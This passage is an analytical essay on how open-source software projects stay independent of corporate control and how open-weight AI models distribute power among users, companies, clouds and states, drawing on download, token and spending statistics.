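Large firms still earn a great deal from Linux. IBM paid $34 billion in 2019 for Red Hat, which sells support for its own version of Linux, and cloud firms rent out Linux servers without owing a fee. Google built Android on the Linux kernel and controls Android through its closed services, which shows that one company can control a product even when part of it comes from an independent project.

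### PostgreSQL

The PostgreSQL database has stayed independent without a copyleft licence. Its permissive licence lets any company sell a closed version, and some do.

PostgreSQL has a core team of seven that coordinates releases, decides who may change the code directly and settles disputes. According to the project's *Core Team* page, the team leaves technical direction to open discussion and appoints its own members. Under an unwritten rule, no company should employ more than half of them.

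Company deals have twice tested PostgreSQL's limit on how many core team members one company can employ. In 2000 the developer Tom Lane suggested that about two of the six members could reasonably work for the same company. *My new job*, a discussion on the project's mailing list, shows that the start-up Great Bridge soon employed three. Great Bridge closed the next year, and PostgreSQL carried on. In 2020 the database company EDB bought a competitor, which left it employing three of the five members. The PostgreSQL Core Team (2020) acknowledged the problem that October and added two people from other companies two weeks later, according to Fundación PostgreSQL's *Is it time to modernize the processes, structure and governance*. In December 2026 EDB employed two of the seven members, and five other companies employed one each.

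The rule works partly because several companies employ the people who understand the code. *Behind Postgres 18* (Giordano, 2025) lists the 35 busiest authors of that version, who made 2,511 of its 3,043 changes. EDB's employees made 26% of those 2,511 changes, Amazon's 22%, Microsoft's 20% and Snowflake's 13%, with Tom Lane making all of Snowflake's.

A company can therefore lose influence when a few people leave. Two of EDB's eight busiest authors, Robert Haas and Richard Guo, had moved to Databricks and Microsoft by December 2026, according to PostgreSQL's list of contributors. Haas calculated in *Who Contributed to PostgreSQL Development in 2025?* (2026) that 26 people wrote 66% of the new lines of code in 2025. If one company hired most of them, it could gain a lot of control without breaking any rule about the core team.

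Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell PostgreSQL as a managed service. This has not led to a fight like the one over Elasticsearch, because no single company pays for most of its development while the cloud firms collect the income. Amazon and Microsoft do much of the development themselves.

### LibreOffice

LibreOffice began as a fork of OpenOffice.org, an office suite sponsored by Sun Microsystems. Oracle bought Sun in January 2010, and that September a group of contributors left to start LibreOffice and a foundation to own it. Oracle kept the old name and later gave the project to another foundation, where it languished. The fork was feasible because Linux distributors already employed some of the programmers and could ship LibreOffice to their users instead of OpenOffice.org.

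The Document Foundation holds LibreOffice's name and money so that no company can control the community, as Vignoli (2026) explains in *Today, we are celebrating sixteen years of LibreOffice's independence*. In April 2026, the foundation took this principle much further by ending the memberships, and so the voting rights, of about 30 people connected with the software company Collabora.

Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Digging into drama at The Document Foundation* that Collabora had made 43% of the changes to LibreOffice in the previous year, while the foundation's eight staff developers had made 37%. The foundation argued that earlier boards had endangered its non-profit status by awarding contracts to companies with representatives on the board, and by letting two of those companies use the LibreOffice name for free in app stores. Collabora replied in *TDF ejects its core developers* that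 it had not had a representative on the board for over two years, and that the foundation was punishing people for their colleagues' old decisions.

Brockmeier thinks the legal concerns were legitimate but doubts that the foundation had to exclude everyone connected to Collabora. The board's term had also ended in February, but it stayed on without holding an election. The foundation's rules kept a company from taking over but did little to protect contributors from the foundation's own board.

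Collabora now plans a simpler suite of its own. LibreOffice has not visibly slowed so far. *LibreOffice project and community recap* (Saunders, 2026) counts 11,676 changes in the year to September, compared with about 11,000 in the year to April (estimated from 4,077 changes by staff, who made 37% of the total). However, about half of the year to September came before the split.

Large firms earn little from LibreOffice directly. In *The past, present and future of office suites*, Vignoli (2026) argues that Microsoft's power lies in its file format, OOXML, which most new office suites support and whose development Microsoft controls in practice. He writes for LibreOffice's foundation, which promotes a rival format, but LibreOffice's programmers do spend a lot of time on compatibility with Microsoft's files.

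### Conditions for independence

Four conditions recur in these projects, though not all of them in every case:

- Several companies of similar size pay for the work.
- No company owns the copyright or the name.
- Users can afford a fork.
- More than one product follows the same standards.

The spread of funding can be measured with a formula that economists use for markets:

N = 1 / (s1² + s2² + s3² + …)

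Each s is one contributor's share of the changes, and N is the number of equal contributors that would give the same concentration. Four companies with a quarter each give N = 4, while one company with 94% gives about 1.1. The table applies the formula to the independent projects and to some projects from earlier sections. The counts cover different periods, so only large differences between projects are meaningful.

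| Project | Largest share of changes | N | Owner of the name | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Intel, 11% | Nearly 30 | Linus Torvalds | Independent |
| PostgreSQL | EDB, 26% | 5.5 | A non-profit | Independent |
| LibreOffice | Collabora, 43% | About 3 | A non-profit | Independent, but split |
| Redis before 2024 | Tencent, about 25% | Below 10 | Redis | Relicensed, then forked |
| PyTorch | Meta, over 70% | About 2 at most | A foundation | Meta keeps much of its influence |
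| Chromium | Google, 94% | 1.1 | Google | Google decides |

Spreading the work among many contributors was not enough to keep Redis independent. Its contributors were probably about as varied as PostgreSQL's, and its licence was also permissive. But one company owned the Redis name and ran the project, so it could put new terms on the version everybody knew. Spreading copyright among many holders protects a project only if the licence is copyleft, as with Linux. Under a permissive licence, ownership of the name matters more.

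A project can stay independent even when a fork would be too expensive to maintain. A reader of Corbet's article counted 36.6 million lines of code in Linux, about as many as in Chromium, and hardly any company could maintain that much code alone. Linux users don't need a fork, because no company decides what goes into the next version. Forks matter most when the other protections fail, as they did with OpenOffice.org and Redis.

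Shared standards are the weakest of the four conditions because they make it easier to leave but don't give anyone a say in decisions. Google controls Chromium even though Apple and Mozilla implement the same web standards, and several office suites can read OOXML even though their developers have little influence over its future.

Kubernetes fits the pattern because its funding is fairly widespread and a foundation owns its name, yet the large cloud firms still earn most of the income from hosting it. The four conditions protect the rights to control a project but have little effect on who earns money from it.

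These are only a few famous projects, and their independence may attract support from many companies as well as result from it. Companies may pay for Linux because nobody controls it, just as chip makers did more work on PyTorch once Meta had promised to share control. A project with a single sponsor therefore can't simply wait for other companies to join.

### Fully open models

An open-weight model can meet some of these conditions, since customers can usually switch to another model or keep the version they have. But a fork lacks the data and code needed to train the next version, both of which come with a fully open model.

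A training run's main cost follows from the earlier formula for its number of operations and the rent for chips:

cost = 6 × weights × tokens / (operations per chip-hour) × (rent per chip-hour)

An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. The estimates in the table assume a rent of $2 an hour, even for models trained on other chips.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Source of computing power | Estimated cost of the main run |
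|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, from Ai2 | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | Ai2's own Nvidia chips | $1.6 million |
| Marin, begun at Stanford | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | Chips donated by Google | $1.6 million |
| Apertus, from Swiss universities | 70 billion | About 15 trillion | Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer | $9 million |

All three projects released their weights and training code, along with their data or the means to rebuild it. The cost estimates leave out salaries, failed experiments and later training, which can cost far more than the main training run. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million over five years for open models. Apertus depended on a grant of computing time from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (*Apertus*, 2025).

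*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Ai2's 32-billion-weight base model beat Marin and the larger Apertus in Ai2's own tests. It came within a few points of strong open-weight models of the time in mathematics and programming. But the leading open-weight model of late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has nearly 90 times as many weights, and no fully open model comes close to it.

Few people use fully open models compared with open-weight models such as Llama. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) puts monthly downloads from Hugging Face in January 2026 at 6 million for a small Llama model and 170,000 for the small version of Olmo 3. Llama had been available much longer, and automated systems inflate such counts, but these factors are unlikely to account for all of a 35-fold difference. Specialised models can do better. CLAP, an audio model that the non-profit LAION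 trained with the help of public supercomputers, had 14 million downloads a month.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes AMD's release of a model with only 16 billion weights, along with the training code, the data mixtures and a saved copy of the model from every major stage. AMD has a commercial reason to publish everything, because anyone who repeats the training will find it easiest to do so on AMD's chips.

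### Public AI

Tan and colleagues propose that public money pay for both training and running open models, under institutions that answer to the public. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) had suggested several forms this could take, including a "public option" like a public bank, a national agency like a health service, and organisations like libraries that help people use many models.

Europe already puts a fair amount of computing power into training. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 institutions, has received over 10 million chip-hours on four public supercomputers, worth over $20 million at $2 an hour. If all the chips were as fast as an H100, that would be enough for the main training run, on 23 trillion tokens, of a model that uses as many weights per token as Kimi K3. But many of the chips are slower, and such a run would leave no chip-hours for experiments. Tan and colleagues call Europe's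 public models "unremarkable" so far, and say that countries spread their computing power too thinly by each training a model for their own language.

Running a model for the public is a separate expense. Suppose a million people each receive 10,000 tokens a day from a model that costs 78 cents per million tokens to run on busy machines, the figure for DeepSeek's V4-Pro in the earlier example. The yearly cost is

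1,000,000 × 10,000 × 365 × $0.78 / 1,000,000 = about $2.8 million

which a small country could easily afford. If each person used an agent that produced a million tokens a day, the cost would be about $285 million. At present the main host of Apertus is a non-profit that runs it on donated computing power.

Critics say that companies already offer cheap or free access and that regulation can deal with abuses. Tan and colleagues reply that companies can withdraw access, as Meta did when it stopped releasing new Llama models, and that regulation can restrain a company but can't make it supply a good model. Both points are fair, but public funding can end too, and BLOOM never had a larger successor.

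The more serious objection is that public projects are slow and easy for interest groups to capture. Tan and colleagues point to GPS, the Hubble telescope and the physics laboratory CERN as successes, but none of these had to match a commercial rival's new product every few months. The LibreOffice dispute shows that a non-profit can also act against its contributors. Tan and colleagues admit that Meta and other companies would gain too, because cheaper public hosting would leave more of the profit to companies that sell applications.

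### Can competing sponsors replace shared ownership?

Most users of open-weight models rely neither on public AI nor on shared ownership, but on competition among companies. If one sponsor stops publishing, they can move to another's model. Suppose there are n sponsors, each with a chance q of stopping in a given year for reasons of its own, and a chance c that something makes all of them stop at once. The chance of losing every sponsor is then

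c + (1 − c) × q^n

With five sponsors and q at 30%, the chance is only 0.2% if c is zero. If c is 10%, the chance rises to 10.2%, and adding more sponsors would hardly help. These probabilities are invented, but a common cause is easy to imagine. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. A Chinese government decision to limit releases could affect all seven.

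Sponsors may also tighten their terms at the same time because they face similar pressures. Zhipu had moved its main models to the MIT licence, but according to Lambert's list of licences, it now requires companies with more than $10 billion in revenue to undergo a security review before using GLM-5.3.

Linux would cope much better with losing a sponsor than an open-weight model like Qwen would. If Intel stopped contributing, Linux would lose about a ninth of its incoming changes, and the other contributors would continue with the same code. If Alibaba stopped releasing Qwen, nobody else could continue its training programme. Users could choose a competitor's model, but competition doesn't give them a say in what sponsors decide.

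Competition has advantages over shared ownership. Sponsors can try different approaches without first persuading a committee, and they have an incentive to keep prices low. New sponsors have also replaced those that left. Chinese models took over much of Llama's role, and Amazon released Ergo in December 2026. This can continue only while new companies can afford to enter. Fully open models help a little, because a newcomer can copy Olmo 3's recipe and avoid many failed experiments. It would still have to pay for scaling from 32 billion weights to the trillions in the leading models.

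## Who gains and who loses power

Competition among model makers gives people a choice of models but no say in what the makers do next. An open release can therefore give someone one kind of power without another. The five that matter here are the power to use a model, change it, make its successor, set terms for others, and earn money from it.

| Power | Effect of publishing the weights | Who holds most of it |
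|---|---|---|
| To use the model | Anyone with suitable hardware can run it | Users and hosting companies |
| To change it | Anyone can compress it or train it further | Many thousands of developers |
| To make its successor | Very little, without the data, staff and chips | The model's maker |
| To set terms for others | Little, since the maker writes the next licence | Makers, clouds, registries and app stores |
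| To earn from it | Income moves from the maker to companies that run it | Closed laboratories, clouds and chip makers |

Open weights spread the power to use and change a model because one person can copy it without taking it from anyone else. The other three powers depend on things nobody can copy for free. Making a successor requires chips, data and experienced staff. Setting terms requires owning something others need, such as the next version or an app store. Earning money requires customers, and most large companies already buy from one of a few cloud providers. Alibaba can let a million people download Qwen without losing any of these advantages.

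### What a concentration index measures

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. It equals 1/N, where N is the number of equal contributors used above for Linux and Chromium. The index is close to 0 when many small firms share a market and 1 when one firm has all of it. If ten developers each have 10% of downloads, the HHI is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If one has 55% and the other nine have 5% each, it is 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325.

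The Gini coefficient, also commonly used, measures inequality among all participants, including the smallest. Suppose 90 hobbyists whose models nobody downloads join the ten equal developers. The HHI stays at 0.10, but the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.90. The original ten are no more powerful than before, so the HHI is the better guide to power.

The result also depends on who gets credit for a download. If all ten developers only offer compressed copies of the same Qwen model, the HHI is 0.10 when the credit goes to them and 1 when it goes to Alibaba.

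### Who makes the models people download

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, applied both measures to Hugging Face's download history from June 2020 to August 2025. Their data cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. To estimate real use, they often counted only downloads in a model's first year, because automated programs keep fetching old models that people no longer need.

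Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads, and the United States had over 60%. The paper puts the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, at around 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers in 2021. These figures are probably swapped, since a 60% share for one country alone gives an HHI of 0.36, and three firms with a combined 60% could hardly give 0.6.

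Concentration fell sharply after the release of Stable Diffusion, which hobbyists adapted in thousands of ways. It began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen together accounted for 14% of a year's downloads. The table shows how the types of developer behind the most downloaded models changed.

| Type of developer | Share of downloads up to 2022 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
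| Individuals | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 5.4% |

Many of the newcomers repackage or adapt other people's models, so the transfer of power from companies to individuals may be smaller than it looks. Among models released in the year to August 2025, LM Studio's community, which converts models into more efficient formats, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%, compared with DeepSeek's 9.6%. The shares of the ten largest developers imply an HHI of about 0.05, the same as if 20 developers had equal shares. That would normally mean a very competitive market, but LM Studio's community can't make a successor to the models it converts.

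Popular models have become harder for outsiders to reproduce. Models with publicly available training data accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

In 2026 Hugging Face reported that the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for the 2,875 models that reached the weekly top 200 at least once, so Hugging Face has probably confused the two groups. Even the larger group is about 0.15% of the models on the site.

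Estimates of China's share differ widely. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models and excluded other kinds, such as image generators.

| Source | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of new models of all kinds, year to August 2025 | 17% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads in the year before March 2026 | 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
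| Lambert and Brand | Tokens from the ten busiest open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 73% |

The lowest figure is low mainly because Longpre and colleagues did not assign individuals or international online groups to any country. Together, these accounted for 58% of downloads. Excluding them, China's share would be about 40%, close to Hugging Face's figure. The 56% is calculated from Lambert and Brand's regional totals, which add up to 2.04 billion downloads, although Lambert and Brand give a total of over 3 billion elsewhere.

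### Why downloads are a poor measure of power

Automated systems inflate download counts, but the counts can also understate use, because a hosting company may download a model once and run it for a million people. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all available measures of adoption "incredibly imprecise".

Total downloads never fall, so they can't show that a company has lost its position. By March 2026, Meta's Llama models had 476 million downloads, second only to Qwen. But Lambert and Brand found that Llama's share of tokens among the busiest open models on OpenRouter had fallen from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. By contrast, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27.2% of those tokens within about a month of its release, without comparably high downloads.

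Small models get more downloads because more people can run them. Lambert and Brand correct for this by comparing each model with others of similar size and age:

relative adoption = D / C

D is the model's downloads a given number of days after release, and C is the downloads of the tenth most downloaded model in its size group at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. Among large models, American ones are therefore more popular than the totals suggest. But people use DeepSeek's models heavily through hosts, and this measure doesn't count that use either.

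Even a perfect count of use would leave out who can make the next model and who gets paid.

### Use and revenue

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) compared use, prices and test scores on OpenRouter, which handles about 1% of the market. Closed models processed about 80% of tokens and brought in nearly 96% of revenue during the study period, which was May to September 2025 according to MIT Sloan. They cost about six times as much per token as open ones on average. Nagle thinks OpenRouter attracts people who are unusually willing to try open models, so open models' share of the whole market was probably even smaller.

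Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that were both more expensive and worse on tests than an available open one. If everyone using these models had switched to the open ones, average prices would have fallen by over 70%. Applied to the whole market, that reduction would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025. This figure probably overestimates waste, because customers may reasonably pay more for reliability, legal protection or a model their staff already know. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they can't separate these reasons.

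Open-weight models have since overtaken closed ones in use. In June 2026 they produced 69% of the OpenRouter tokens that the investor Tunguz classified as open or closed. Spending has shifted much less, according to figures from Vercel's gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter. The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), the July figures from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figures from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

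| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average price of closed tokens compared with open ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | Under 4% | About 10 times or more |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6 times |
| August | 56% | 14% | 8 times |

The July figures cover only four Chinese makers, and the August ones may cover more, which would exaggerate the increase. Vercel also values every request at the maker's list price, even if another company ran the model and kept the money.

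Spending on the gateway is more concentrated than token use. In July, Anthropic had 30% of tokens, DeepSeek about 25%, OpenAI 13% and Google 11%, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 0.18 to 0.20, depending on how the remaining tokens were divided. But Anthropic received 65% of spending, which alone puts the HHI for spending at 0.42 or more.

### The argument that openness leaves concentration intact

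In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) argue that open AI does not spread power by itself and may concentrate it further. They accept that open models help people inspect, reuse and adapt AI, but their argument is about everything AI needs besides the models.

Meta funded and directed the development of the software framework PyTorch, and Google did the same for TensorFlow, so outsiders' work fits easily into the two companies' products. This is still largely true of PyTorch because Meta writes most of the code, even though a foundation now owns the project.

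The premise about computing power is the strongest. Developers need expensive chips to train a large model and to serve it to many people, and publishing the weights doesn't make the chips cheaper. Widder and colleagues cite a rough estimate that running ChatGPT for a week cost more than training the model behind it. The problem has grown since 2023 because the best open-weight models now need at least eight data-centre chips to run.

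Data and labour are further barriers. Anyone can download a large collection of web text, but a developer has to filter it, combine it with other sources and pay people to label examples and rate answers. BLOOM's developers, for instance, combined 498 datasets. Newcomers can now avoid some of this work by training on another model's answers, although closed laboratories are trying to prevent this.

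Widder and colleagues argue from history that large companies know how to benefit from open projects, citing IBM's investment in Linux, Google's release of Android, Amazon's version of MongoDB, and PyTorch. These cases are less alike than this argument implies. IBM used Linux to weaken Microsoft but never gained control of Linux. MongoDB's own employees wrote most of its code, so Amazon was not mainly exploiting volunteers.

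One argument is that companies that release open models get free work from outsiders. After Meta's first LLaMA model leaked, a Google engineer wrote in a leaked memo that Meta had "garnered an entire planet's worth of free labor". The advantage was temporary, because outsiders could take their techniques to other models. Lambert and Brand found that by February 2026 only 11% of new derivatives started from a Meta model.

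Finally, companies that present openness as a cure for concentration can use that claim to argue for lighter regulation, without reducing their control of chips and data.

If the premises about chips, data and labour are right, openness is not enough to spread power. The evidence supports this conclusion well, although Moonshot and DeepSeek have made leading models without being technology giants.

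Whether openness makes concentration worse depends on what would happen if the same models were closed. Chip owners would then still have their chips, and fewer companies could offer a good model. Openness can strengthen a firm that sells computing power and faces little competition, as in the earlier example of complements, but it weakens companies whose business is selling models. Widder and colleagues are therefore more convincing about chips and cloud computing than about AI as a whole.

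### How open weights limit the power of firms

Defenders of open weights can point to lower prices, the ability to leave a provider, and protection against a model being withdrawn. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla's finding that the cost of running open models has fallen by a factor of 6 to 50 in three years. According to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), the average token price on OpenRouter fell 83% between January and November 2026.

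Much of a fall in the average price can come from customers choosing cheaper models. On Vercel's gateway, the average price fell by 13.6% in July, but it would have stayed almost flat if customers had kept June's mix of models. In the same month, Anthropic's prices rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times the average of the other makers, partly because its most expensive model had returned. Open weights clearly give people a cheaper choice, but these figures give little sign that they force down the prices of the strongest closed models.

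Customers do use their freedom to leave. Among the teams that used Vercel's gateway heavily in both June and July, three-quarters changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. These teams are not typical, because they had chosen a service on which switching takes one line of code. They could also switch between closed models, but open weights let customers keep the same model and change the company that runs it.

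### The withdrawal of June 2026

Open and closed models should differ most clearly when somebody wants to switch a model off. When Anthropic withdrew its two strongest models for 18 days on the Commerce Department's orders, its customers could not move to another host, whereas users of an open-weight model could have.

The models became available again on 1 July. Vercel found that daily use of one of them, Claude Fable 5, returned almost exactly to its earlier level. But nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before, which suggests that many earlier customers had found alternatives. This doesn't show how many, since all the earlier customers could have come back and still made up only a tenth of a larger group. It also doesn't show whether those who left chose open models. Open-weight models had been gaining use since April, but Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 was also available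 in July.

The withdrawal therefore supports the claim that open weights prevent a single firm, or a government acting through it, from switching a model off. But most people who use a large open-weight model rent it from a host. The American government could order American cloud providers to stop selling access to Kimi K3, and customers without their own machines would then need a host in another country.

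A company can estimate how much this protection is worth. Suppose it loses $20,000 for each day without its usual model, and an open-weight substitute can do 80% of the work. In an 18-day withdrawal the substitute saves

18 × $20,000 × 0.8 = $288,000

If the chance of such a withdrawal is 5% a year, the protection is worth about $14,400 a year. That may pay for testing a substitute and keeping an account with a host, but not for two weeks' rent on the sixteen chips Kimi K3 can require. Few companies will therefore buy the full protection that open weights make possible.

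### Effects on five groups

Individual users gain most if they have some technical skill. Half of all model downloads in 2025 were of models with about 406 million weights or fewer, which an ordinary laptop can run. People who run a model on their own laptop can keep their data private and don't have to worry that a company will withdraw the model. But most people use AI through a chatbot, a phone or a workplace program, where the provider chooses the model. Open weights may make those products cheaper without giving users any more control.

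Start-ups that build applications gain more than those that sell models. According to Hugging Face, the American start-up Thinking Machines based all the model options in its product Tinker on open weights. But a start-up can earn money from its own model if the model is good enough. In July, Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for over 90% of the growth in open-weight spending on Vercel's gateway, at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. Even so, Moonshot had only 2.3% of total spending.

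Cloud and chip firms gain the most income because every copy of a model needs hardware to run on. The large clouds gain more than independent hosts. Open weights also let Nvidia's competitors adapt popular models to their own chips without asking the model's maker. Hugging Face reports that Alibaba has invested in chips designed to run open models in Chinese data centres.

Closed laboratories have lost much of the routine work but little of the money so far. The four largest received at least 93% of gateway spending throughout the seven months before July, when their share fell to 89%. Google lost the most, with its share of tokens falling from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July. DeepSeek took most of what Google lost in July. Anthropic kept over 60% of spending throughout. A laboratory with the best model can still set its own terms for difficult work, but one that competes on price has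 far less power than it did a year earlier.

Open-weight models give states without their own AI laboratory some independence from foreign companies. These states can train a model further on local data, run it on machines in their own country and keep it if relations with the maker's government worsen. A government that relied on Anthropic's withdrawn models would have lost them because of a decision made in Washington. South Korea has gone further by choosing five companies to build domestic models. Three of these models were among the most popular new ones on Hugging Face at the same time in February 2026.

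Most countries can't afford to do the same, and the models they download may handle their languages badly. These countries still need imported chips and rely on others to release newer models.
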